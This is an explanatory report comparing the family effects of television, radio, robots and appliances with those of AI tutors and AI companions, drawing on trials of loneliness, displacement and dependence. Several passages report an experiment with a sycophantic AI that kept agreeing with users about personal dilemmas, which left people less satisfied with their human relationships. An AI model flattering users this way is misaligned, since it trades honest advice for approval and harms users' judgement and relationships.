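Reminders could make kin work fairer if a husband used them to remember his own mother's birthday. The British adults in Frampton and colleagues' survey had little help of this kind with birthdays and Christmas. The history of the telephone and email suggests that women will do most of this work with AI too, unless husbands get the reminders and make the calls themselves.

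## Television, family time and children

Most telephone calls last minutes, but television filled hours of the day, much of which had to come from other activities. Researchers call this displacement. In Javanese villages, better television and radio reception reduced participation in local groups. West Germans who gained a commercial channel did less housework and became more satisfied with their lives. The effect on children seems to have depended on what they watched and what they would otherwise have been doing. Recent trials of AI tutors fit a similar pattern, although other differences between the trials could explain their results.

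### Where the hours came from

In *Make Room for TV* (1992), the historian Lynn Spigel describes how American magazines and advertisers after the Second World War promised that a television would bring parents and children together in one room. Critics, however, warned that families would stop talking and that children would suffer.

Worries about television's effects on children lasted for decades. *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes how television became a popular explanation for a fall in American students' verbal test scores in the 1970s. In 2001 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended severely limiting young children's viewing. The German politician Ursula von der Leyen once said that television "makes you fat, stupid, sad, and violent".

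By 1950, American households with a television were already watching for more than four and a half hours a day. Some of that time didn't replace other activities, because people can iron or cook with the set on. In West Germany in 1987, the average set ran for about four hours a day, but people reported watching for only 131 minutes.

A Canadian survey from 1959 shows where children found the time. Researchers compared two similar towns in the west of the country, only one of which had television. The table shows how first-graders in that town spent their days differently from those in the other:

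| Activity | Difference in minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Watching television | +100 |
| Listening to the radio | −35 |
| Playing | −33 |
| Reading and watching films | −20 |
| Sleeping | −13 |

The reductions add up to 101 minutes, almost exactly the time the children spent watching. Sixth-graders also spent 15 fewer minutes on homework. In Boston in 1950 and 1951, Eleanor Maccoby matched children with and without a television by age, sex and social background. The children with a television went to bed almost half an hour later and spent over an hour less a day in active play.

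The number of hours a child watches television is not enough to predict its effect, because the effect also depends on what the viewing replaces. A child who watches instead of listening to the radio probably loses little, but one who gives up sleep or homework may lose more.

### Fewer groups in Javanese villages

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that television had played a major part in Americans' withdrawal from clubs and other organised groups. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, points out that Putnam's only evidence of cause and effect was a study of three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues visited one of them, which they called Notel, before television reached it and again two years later, and compared it with the other two, which already had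 television. After the broadcasts began, people in Notel took part in fewer community activities. But because only one town gained television, the decline could have had a local cause, such as a mill closing or a new road opening.

Olken compared far more places, surveying over 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Mountains there blocked the signal to some villages but not to others in the same district. He left out two subdistricts with unusually good or bad reception. In the rest, the number of channels a village received had little to do with what it was like before private television arrived.

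Each extra channel led villagers to spend about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, split equally between the two. Radio reception tended to be better where television reception was better, so Olken could not separate the effects of the two. With each extra channel, a village had about 7% fewer social groups, and attendance at meetings was 11% lower, according to the heads of its hamlets. Villagers' own reports showed a smaller fall in attendance, of about 4%, which could have been due to chance.

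Groups in which neighbours pool their savings declined more, with 14% fewer groups for each extra channel. Attendance at religious groups did not fall. Villagers do not seem to have replaced meetings with informal visits, because visits also became somewhat less common, especially to and from homes without a television.

Olken checked the result against a second natural experiment. Outside the capital, Indonesians had only one station, run by the government, until 1993, when private stations began broadcasting to some areas but not others. He compared the same areas before and after this change and found that each extra channel reduced an adult's chance of taking part in any group in a three-month period by 2.4 percentage points.

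Missed meetings account for only a little of the extra viewing and listening. Adults attended about 11 meetings in three months, so an 11% fall means they missed about one. The extra 14 minutes a day added up to 21 hours over the same period. The rest of that time must have come from other activities, or from listening to the radio while doing something else.

About a quarter of villagers said that people in general could be trusted, and each extra channel also lowered that share by about 4 percentage points. Trust in people from their own neighbourhood hardly changed.

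Olken found no sign that weaker community life led to worse government, as Putnam had argued. Each village was building a road with public money. Where reception was better, fewer people came to the meetings about the road, but just as many spoke. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate their actual cost, and found no more money missing in villages with better reception.

Olken did not measure what happened inside the home. Villagers who went out less may have spent more evenings with their families, as the early advertisements promised, but a family can watch a programme together without talking.

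### Happier viewers in West Germany

Chadi and Hoffmann (2026), in *Television, health, and happiness*, used another accident of broadcasting. West Germans had only a few public channels until 1984, and few homes could receive the new commercial channels by cable for several years after that. In 1988, a handful of transmitters built decades earlier for public broadcasting happened to have a powerful frequency free. Millions of people in the west of the country could suddenly watch the commercial channel RTLplus, while people out of range could not.

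A national survey had interviewed the same people every year, so Chadi and Hoffmann could follow them through the change. Between 1987 and 1989, people in range of the strongest transmitter began watching about 1.6 hours more television a week, on top of an average of about 20. They cut their housework by a similar amount. Their time on childcare, paid work and hobbies did not change.

RTLplus did not make cleaning quicker, yet people did less of it, apparently because they had something they preferred to do. Some of the long decline in housework could have happened for the same reason, rather than because of appliances.

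The new viewers were no less satisfied with their health and did not go to the doctor more often. Their satisfaction with life rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and it was still higher in 1992. Heavy viewers in the same survey were less satisfied than light viewers, as earlier researchers had found. But this link disappeared when Chadi and Hoffmann tracked changes in each person over time. Unhappiness probably led people to watch more television, rather than the other way around.

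It is hard to believe that 1.6 extra hours of television a week produced the whole gain. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction by between half a point and a full point on the same scale. By Chadi and Hoffmann's estimate, one or two more hours of television a week could make up for a third or more of that loss. The new channel may also have given people better programmes for some of the 20 hours they were already watching.

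The main estimate also depends on a single region, where something else could have made people happier in 1989. Chadi and Hoffmann got similar results when they added areas with weaker transmitters, which makes that explanation less likely.

The Javanese and German results can both be right because they measure different things. A villager may sensibly stay at home because it is more enjoyable than a meeting, yet still lose out when the neighbours do the same and a savings group they valued closes.

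The German survey would probably have missed such a loss. It covered seven kinds of activity, none of them specific to clubs or seeing friends. German viewers may also have had less group life to lose than Javanese villagers, who attended a meeting almost every week.

### Preschool television and test scores

The best early evidence on television and children comes from a delay in licensing. The American government stopped approving new stations between 1948 and 1952 because signals from neighbouring areas were interfering with one another, so some cities got television several years later than others.

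Gentzkow and Shapiro combined these dates with the 1965 test scores of over 300,000 students aged about 11, 14 and 17. In a city where television arrived in 1951, the 17-year-olds had spent their first three years without it, while the 11-year-olds had grown up with it. In a city that had television by 1948, both groups had it from the start. If television harmed children, the older students should have done better relative to the younger ones in the city that got it later.

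*Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) estimated that each extra year of preschool television exposure raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 51st percentile, and the true effect could be zero. The study could rule out harm of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Over five preschool years, the total loss could still be as large as 0.15 standard deviations, which is modest but worth avoiding.

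The comparison also shows why simpler studies have conflicting results. When Gentzkow and Shapiro compared heavy and light viewers in the same data, television seemed to help if they adjusted for race and parents' education but not wealth, and to do harm if they adjusted for wealth but not family background.

The benefits were largest for children who did not speak English at home, children whose mothers had not finished high school, and non-white children. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the effect depends on how educational a child's other activities would have been. Hours of television in English could help a child who otherwise heard little of the language, but do nothing for one who would have spent the time with a talkative parent.

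Later research in Norway points to harm. Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed (2019) studied the uneven spread of cable television and found that boys with more access to commercial channels in childhood had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. Chadi and Hoffmann mention that the harm was greater in more educated families. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation, since television probably replaced more stimulating activities for those boys.

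### What Sesame Street added

*Sesame Street*, which began in 1969, was designed to prepare disadvantaged children for school, and about a third of American children aged 2 to 5 were soon watching it. Researchers first tried to test it by encouraging a randomly chosen group of families to watch, but so many of the other families watched too that the comparison failed.

The next year the researchers chose places where poor families could not easily receive the programme. They gave cable television to a random group of families in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and a device for receiving the right channel to families in Los Angeles. Kearney and Levine (2015) report in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* that children in these families gained 0.36 standard deviations on a vocabulary test compared with the others. The researchers also encouraged the families to watch, which may have made parents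 pay more attention to learning, so the programme may not account for the whole gain.

Kearney and Levine then looked for lasting effects. *Sesame Street* aired mostly on public stations. Many of these used frequencies that older sets could not receive, and only about two-thirds of Americans lived where they could get the show. In places with better reception, children young enough to have watched before starting school were more likely to be in the right grade for their age in 1980. The benefit was greatest for boys, Black children and children in poor areas. The evidence on the children's eventual education and earnings was inconclusive.

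The programme had weak competition for a child's time. In 1970 only 9% of three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds went to preschool, and much of the other children's television was cartoons and comedies. A preschooler today would probably gain less from watching the programme, because it might take the place of a nursery class or a better programme.

The effects of what children watched are hard to separate in this evidence from the effects of what they gave up to watch it. The Norwegian boys and the *Sesame Street* audience watched different programmes in different decades and gave up different activities. A clean test would show similar children different programmes at the same hour, or the same programme in place of different activities.

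### Three trials of AI tutors

An AI tutor also replaces something else a student could be doing. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers used the company's AI system in half of their maths lessons. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor attached to the maths practice site Khan Academy, with struggling students in Tennessee. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that University of Maryland instructors added to their course websites.

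| Trial | What students did less of | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone: 1,763 students in 12 schools, eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | Test scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee: 18 middle schools, two years | Small-group teaching, worksheets and other maths software | Test scores up 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year |
| Maryland: 2,379 undergraduates, one semester | Online discussions, assignments and quizzes | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

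The Sierra Leonean gain would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the Maryland loss would move one to about the 36th. Both figures are uncertain. The true effect in Sierra Leone could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The Maryland figure compares sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated loss was smaller, at 0.29, and could more easily be due to chance.

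Much of the pattern could be due to what the tutor replaced. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so the AI may have been better than many ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, students in the comparison group often used maths software too, but without a chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains resembled those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

The Tennessee students also used the tutor too little for it to replace much. The typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

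Students in Maryland seem to have used the assistant in place of some of their own work. Their recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations, a very large drop. Almost three-quarters of their requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on something they had written or solved. Users were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. Liu and colleagues note that some of this replacement is harmless, such as asking the assistant for a deadline instead of opening the course page, but skipping a quiz is more worrying.

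### Other explanations for the difference

The trials differed in too many ways to show that displacement was the cause. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each topic, put students in pairs with the AI and led a discussion afterwards. In Maryland, students could use the assistant however they liked. The trials also differed in students' ages, subjects, AI models and outcome measures. A course grade, unlike a maths test score, depends partly on handing in work.

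Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, put more weight on structure. Their experiment with maths practice had its most encouraging results when the AI was part of a routine that required students to keep practising until they had mastered an exercise. Structure and displacement may be closely related, since such a routine stops students from using the tutor to avoid practice.

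A teacher's involvement may also help. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Liu, of 6,000 Arizona middle school students whose teachers could assign them problems on a site with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar students who did less. But the students were not randomly assigned, and the more motivated ones may have practised more.

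A larger university trial gives some support to the displacement explanation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The students learned more, and their recorded activity in the course did not change. If lost participation caused the harm in Maryland, we would expect better results where participation held up.

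A smaller experiment complicates the advice teachers might draw from this. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with a reward for doing well. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unlimited access did better than those who had to read on their own first. Students who expect an exam without the tutor have a good reason to keep reading, but a child finishing a homework worksheet may not.

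### Chatbots in a child's day

These trials took place in schools and universities, so they can't show what children give up when they use a chatbot at home. The Sierra Leone trial is a poor guide to how children use one in their bedrooms without a teacher. A child using a general chatbot is closer to the Maryland students, who could choose what to ask and which work to skip.

An AI tutor could help one child and hold back another, depending on what it replaces. A child who would otherwise have given up on fractions loses nothing useful by asking a chatbot to explain them. If the chatbot replaces a paid human tutor, the child may lose little. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, though those students were adults. But a child who would have solved a problem alone misses the practice by getting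 the answer from a chatbot.

Television displaced other activities mainly by taking up time, but a chatbot can displace a child's work by doing it in seconds. Screen time wouldn't capture this, because a child who copies an essay spends less time on the screen than one who writes it. Long conversations with an AI companion would be more like television, since they could take hours from play, sleep or friends.

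Researchers could measure both kinds of displacement by giving some families a chatbot earlier than others, collecting diaries from all of them, and testing what the children can do without help. The diaries would need to cover the whole day, unlike the browsing records that showed ChatGPT users spending more time on online leisure.

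## Company from a device, from radio voices to AI companions

Radio and television kept people company long before chatbots did. Researchers found that viewers could feel close to performers without lacking friends. Unlike a broadcast performer, an AI companion replies to the user. In trials lasting two to four weeks, talking to an AI could lift people's mood for a while but did little to reduce their loneliness. In another trial, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Almost all of this research studies individuals, so researchers know much less about couples, siblings, or parents and children.

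### Friends on the radio

In 1956 the American social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how people come to feel that they know someone on the radio or television. They called this para-social interaction. A host looked into the camera, chatted as if to one person and paused as if for a reply. Viewers came back every day, learned the host's habits and began to think of the host as a friend, although the host did not know they existed. Horton and Wohl called the relationship "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer", and a viewer who disliked it could only switch off.

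Their most extreme example was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme on which an unnamed woman spoke to each listener as though he were her lover. They expected most people to enjoy such attachments alongside an ordinary social life, and thought the attachments could comfort people isolated by age, disability or shyness. They worried only about people who used them as a substitute for real relationships. These views came from interpreting the programmes, and they did not measure how viewers' friendships changed.

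In 1985 Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell found that lonelier viewers of local television news did not feel closer to the newscasters, which is evidence against the idea that people use performers mainly to replace missing friends. In 2009, however, Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg reported that students turned to their favourite programmes when they felt lonely. In an experiment, thinking about a favourite programme also softened the drop in mood and self-esteem that students felt after recalling trouble in a close relationship.

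Neither study shows whether viewers later saw less of their friends. Television can also reduce contact by taking up the evening, as it seems to have done in the Javanese villages, even if no one treats a performer as a friend.

### Robot dogs and smart speakers

Robotic toys could react to the person in front of them, which a broadcaster could not. In a 2006 study, Peter Kahn and colleagues watched 80 preschool children play with AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, and with a stuffed dog. When asked, the children described the two in similar ways, but they tried more often to get AIBO to respond and handled the stuffed dog more roughly. A small amount of responsiveness was enough to change how the children played. But AIBO could not hold a conversation, and a single play session can't show how a talking toy would affect a child's friendships.

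Adults can also become attached to quite limited machines. Some owners of Jibo, the family robot, campaigned to save it from shutdown and tried to reverse-engineer it to keep it running, according to Hester.

It is unclear whether such devices make old people less lonely. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials with 190 participants. On average, loneliness fell by about 0.67 standard deviations, which would be a large benefit. But the results varied so much between trials that the true average effect could be anything from a very large fall to a large rise.

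Two studies of voice assistants are more encouraging, though neither is conclusive. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. These users may have differed from infrequent users in other ways. In the second study, 50 older people with chronic pain followed voice-assistant routines twice a day for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell among those with an enhanced routine. Both groups used the assistant, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

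### When the machine answers

The New Yorker's *When A.I. is a member of the family* (2026) follows Roschelle, an Ohio mother who bought an Alexa smart speaker when her two daughters were five and six. She had been going through jumbo packs of sticky notes to keep track of appointments and school forms. She eventually had nine Alexas around the house so she would not miss a reminder.

In the summer of 2025 they became chattier, after Amazon had introduced a new AI version. The device, which Roschelle called Sapphire, began to compliment her taste in music. She told it more about herself, and it brought up her love of Nirvana and how hard December was for her. It also interpreted her dreams. Roschelle still talked to the people in her life, but Sapphire was always available. Her daughters, now teenagers, had tried AI too. According to Axios, one regularly talked to ChatGPT and the other briefly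 confided in a mental health chatbot called Tomo.

One family can't show how common this is, but Roschelle's experience illustrates how AI differs from a radio voice. The Lonesome Gal said the same words to every listener, while Sapphire replied to Roschelle, remembered what she said and adapted to her. Roschelle had bought the device for reminders, not companionship, and a software update made it more like a companion. Amazon told the magazine that it had notified customers and explained how to opt out.

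### Six trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials of AI conversation. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

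Over the month, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But the trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so something else, such as the season or a holiday, could have caused these changes.

Later trials made other comparisons. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much an AI acted like someone seeking friendship. Adjusting the model's internal calculations let them make it warmer or colder in small steps. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared the companion app Replika with word games. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there in which new students texted a supportive chatbot, texted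 another student or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested an AI that kept agreeing with people about their personal dilemmas (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026).

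| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Loneliness, or the closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Voice or text; different topics | Very slightly lower with voice than with text |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, 4 weeks | Warmer or colder AI | No clear difference in social health (0.04 standard deviations) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
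| UBC | 296 students, 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or diary | Fell only with a fellow student |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 American adults, 3 weeks | Agreeable, neutral, challenging or no AI | Satisfaction with social life 0.19 points lower (on a 7-point scale) with agreeable AI than with neutral AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for 1 day | 0.10 standard deviations lower after 14 days without AI |

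### Loneliness

Two of these trials compared a chatbot with an activity that did not involve AI, and the chatbot did not reduce loneliness in either. Only 155 people finished Guingrich and Graziano's trial, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. Kirk and colleagues had a much larger sample. Their measure of social health combined loneliness with how connected people felt to others, and their result makes it unlikely that a warmer AI improves social health by more than about 0.1 standard deviations in a month.

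In a study at the University of British Columbia, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting a chatbot did no better than keeping a diary, although the chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

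*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises two doubts about this comparison. The paired students had met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The paper also cites experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

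AI may provide relief that soon wears off, which would reconcile these results. The Canadian students felt less negative after chatting with the bot than after writing in the diary, but they were no less lonely two weeks later. In the British trial, the warmer AI lifted people's mood more than the colder one, but this benefit shrank as the sessions went on.

Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI. The fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations, although ChatGPT records from participants who shared them no longer showed a clear difference in use. The general mood of those who had stopped did not improve.

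Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. So giving up AI meant losing more than an artificial friend. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

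The effect is small and could be partly due to expectations, because participants knew they had given up AI and may have made a point of being sociable. By the end, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but the researchers got similar estimates when they adjusted for this difference. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. This pattern is hard to explain if AI simply takes up hours that people would spend with friends.

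### Time with other people

People can feel lonely in company and content alone, so most of these researchers measured social contact separately from loneliness. People who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. The average increase in time spent socialising could have been due to chance, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Those who gave up AI did not work noticeably less, so the extra contact did not seem to replace work.

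AI can also change how people feel about their friends without changing how often they see them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people assigned to the agreeable AI spent as much time with others as those assigned to the neutral one, but rated their social interactions slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Those with the agreeable AI had come to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The researchers think this may have raised the standard they held their friends to. If so, the effect would be similar to how easier washing raised expectations of clean clothes.

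The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. But people seem to like being agreed with. When 500 other people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Their main reasons were that it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to, though they did not rate its advice as more useful.

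### Emotional dependence

Researchers usually measure emotional dependence by asking whether people feel they need the AI and would be upset to lose it. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, about ending conversations with the warmer AI than with the colder one. This sadness grew over the month, even as people found the warmer AI less engaging. Its lead over the colder AI in engagement ratings fell from 11 points at first to 4 by the twentieth session.

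About 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a warm AI instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The researchers inferred the pattern from trends in people's ratings, so it is a possible warning sign rather than a diagnosis. People became most attached to a moderately warm AI, and an overly warm one put them off. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, so memory may matter less than Roschelle's story suggests, at least over four weeks.

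In Fang and colleagues' trial, a more human voice did not make people more dependent on the chatbot. At the same level of daily use, people who typed were slightly more dependent than people who talked. But having a voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, so adjusting for time spent can bias this comparison.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. These were only correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not how long people used it. Someone whose friends were away that month, for example, may have had more time to talk to ChatGPT.

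This kind of link can be misleading. Suppose an AI companion has no effect on anyone's loneliness, and 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use the AI every day, as do a tenth of the other 800.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Everyone else | 100 | 720 | 12% |

Daily users of the AI are more than four times as likely to be lonely, only because lonely people were more likely to start using it. Even if the AI made users a little less lonely, they could still be lonelier on average than everyone else. Similarly, unhappy West Germans watched more television, but television does not seem to have made them unhappy.

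Following people for longer helps only partly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who did had lower well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots replace human company.

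But Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot afterwards. After the researchers accounted for later chatbot use, use at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not take part again, and their experiences may have differed.

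### Teenagers

Surveys give very different impressions of how many teenagers use AI for company. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions and 52% used them at least a few times a month. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers a few months later, reports that only 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

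The wording probably explains much of the gap. Common Sense Media's definition of a companion included role-playing with characters from a favourite show, as well as using ChatGPT as a companion. A teenager who once role-played with a fictional character for fun could count as a companion user, but might not describe this to Pew as casual conversation or support.

Few teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey seemed to have replaced their friends. AiNews' *72% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Companions, New Study Finds* reports that 6% spent more time with AI than with friends and 39% used AI conversations to practise social skills. But 31% found talking to AI companions at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, according to Futurism. The survey can't show whether those teenagers already had difficult friendships, or whether practising with AI helped anyone handle a real conversation.

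Some younger children use AI heavily too. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly a quarter used AI every day. In *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026), 20% of the young people who used AI, and 42% of those who used it daily, said they would find it hard to stay away. Their use included homework and games as well as company, so these answers do not measure emotional dependence.

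### Couples, parents and children

None of the six trials recruited whole families. The closest evidence on couples comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 592 people discussed a problem with an AI and then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. After talking to the agreeable AI, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, and stronger for friends or relatives than for romantic partners. The researchers did not check whether those conversations later took place or how they went.

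Parents often don't know that their teenagers use chatbots. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that 64% of teenagers in the Pew survey said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents thought their teenager did. According to a summary of Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, 18% of parents approved of teenagers using chatbots for emotional support, and about 40% had never discussed chatbots with their teenager.

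These figures matter because one person's use can affect the rest of the family. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told Axios that the "unit of impact is often the family". If a daughter tells ChatGPT about a falling-out at school, she may feel better, but her mother may not learn that anything is wrong. Her brother, who used to hear about such things on the walk home, may notice only that she talks less. A survey of the daughter's loneliness would miss both effects. To detect them, researchers would have to ask everyone in the household who confides in whom, before and after one of them starts using AI.

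### Relief or lost practice

The case for AI company is strongest for people who have little other company. A widower who can't leave the house may lose nothing by talking to a machine in the evening, and even an hour of better mood is worth having. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the Canadian study, notes that university students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as the elderly. Most of the trials recruited students or members of online survey panels, so they provide little evidence about people like the widower.

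The case against AI companions is that human relationships take practice. Amelia Miller, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is particularly concerned about people relying on AI for advice. According to the center's *Love in the Time of A.I. Companions* (2026), she thinks even low-stakes exchanges teach people skills they need for closer relationships. Asking a neighbour how to fix a tap, for example, means interrupting them, owing them a small favour and perhaps listening to a long answer. The people who turned to friends and relatives after giving up ChatGPT were having more exchanges like this.

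But people could have fewer conversations without becoming worse at them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people expected more effort and enjoyed their social lives slightly less, but did not test how well those people handled disagreements. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, concludes that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups of users but have not measured how much of either AI causes across whole populations.

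The history of radio, television and robots shows that people can grow fond of a voice or a machine without being lonely, so a teenager's affection for a chatbot does not by itself show that something is wrong. Horton and Wohl's distinction between adding to a social life and replacing one still applies, because the same app could give the widower company and discourage a student from visiting a neighbor across the hall.

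History is a poorer guide to devices that can reply. A radio listener who wanted advice or an argument still had to find another person, but an AI companion can provide both at any hour. A child who grows up with one won't first have the decades of practice with other people that someone who started in their forties had, and month-long trials of adults can't show how much that matters.

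## Dependence on devices, skills and suppliers

A family can come to depend on a device because the alternatives have disappeared, because nobody at home can do the job without it, or because one company controls how it works. Appliances helped eliminate some alternatives and made some skills rare, but a company that sold a refrigerator had little control over it afterwards. The company behind an AI assistant can change it, raise its price or sell the family's conversations years after the family started using it.

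### When the alternatives close

Home washing machines and cars took customers away from laundries and delivery services, which moved that work to housewives and made it harder for other families to keep relying on those services. By 1930 the United States had about 26 million registered cars for 30 million households. In Invention & Technology, Cowan lists tradespeople who had stopped coming to the house, including the iceman, the milkman, the knife sharpener and the seamstress.

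Suppose, for example, that a laundry spends $60 a day to run a van that collects from 60 homes. The van costs almost as much to run when it makes fewer stops, so each household that leaves raises the cost for those that stay.

| | Homes on the round | Each home's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone buys a washing machine | 60 | $1.00 |
| After 20 families buy one | 40 | $1.50 |
| After 10 more leave because of the price | 30 | $2.00 |
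| After another 15 leave | 15 | $4.00 |

Eventually the laundry cancels the round, and the last 15 families have to buy a machine, carry their washing into town or do it by hand. The first 20 families bought machines because they preferred them. Many of the others would have kept the van at a dollar a day, but nobody offered that any more. None of the early buyers had a reason to consider how their choice would affect their neighbours.

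Alternatives sometimes return in another form. Laundromats let people use a washing machine without owning one, and supermarkets now deliver groceries that customers order online.

The help that schools, clinics, insurers and benefits offices give families could disappear, as the laundry van did. These organizations pay staff to answer the telephone and explain letters, and if most families ask an assistant instead, each remaining call will cost more to answer. Amazon already advertises that customers can email a school schedule to Alexa+, its newer assistant, and have the dates added to the family calendar. A school that expects parents to do this has less reason to send a short list of the dates that matter.

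Shops are adopting assistants faster. In May 2026 Amazon put an Alexa assistant into its shopping app and website, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). It replaced Rufus, an earlier assistant that more than 300 million customers had used in 2025. But public offices are a greater concern, because a family can't choose a different tax office, although legislators can require these offices to keep a telephone line and a paper form. A shop that became difficult to use without an assistant would risk losing customers to a competitor. Poorer households use AI less than richer ones and are more likely to need a benefits office.

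### Skills that families lost

Before antibiotics, mothers taught their daughters how to nurse the seriously ill and prepare a body for burial. Few parents could do all of this today, and they are better off, because medicine has made most of it unnecessary. Some of the lost knowledge was also poor. The Oklahoma mother who wrote to her daughter about cholera recommended mustard plasters and hot bricks, but cholera kills by dehydration, and neither remedy replaces lost fluid.

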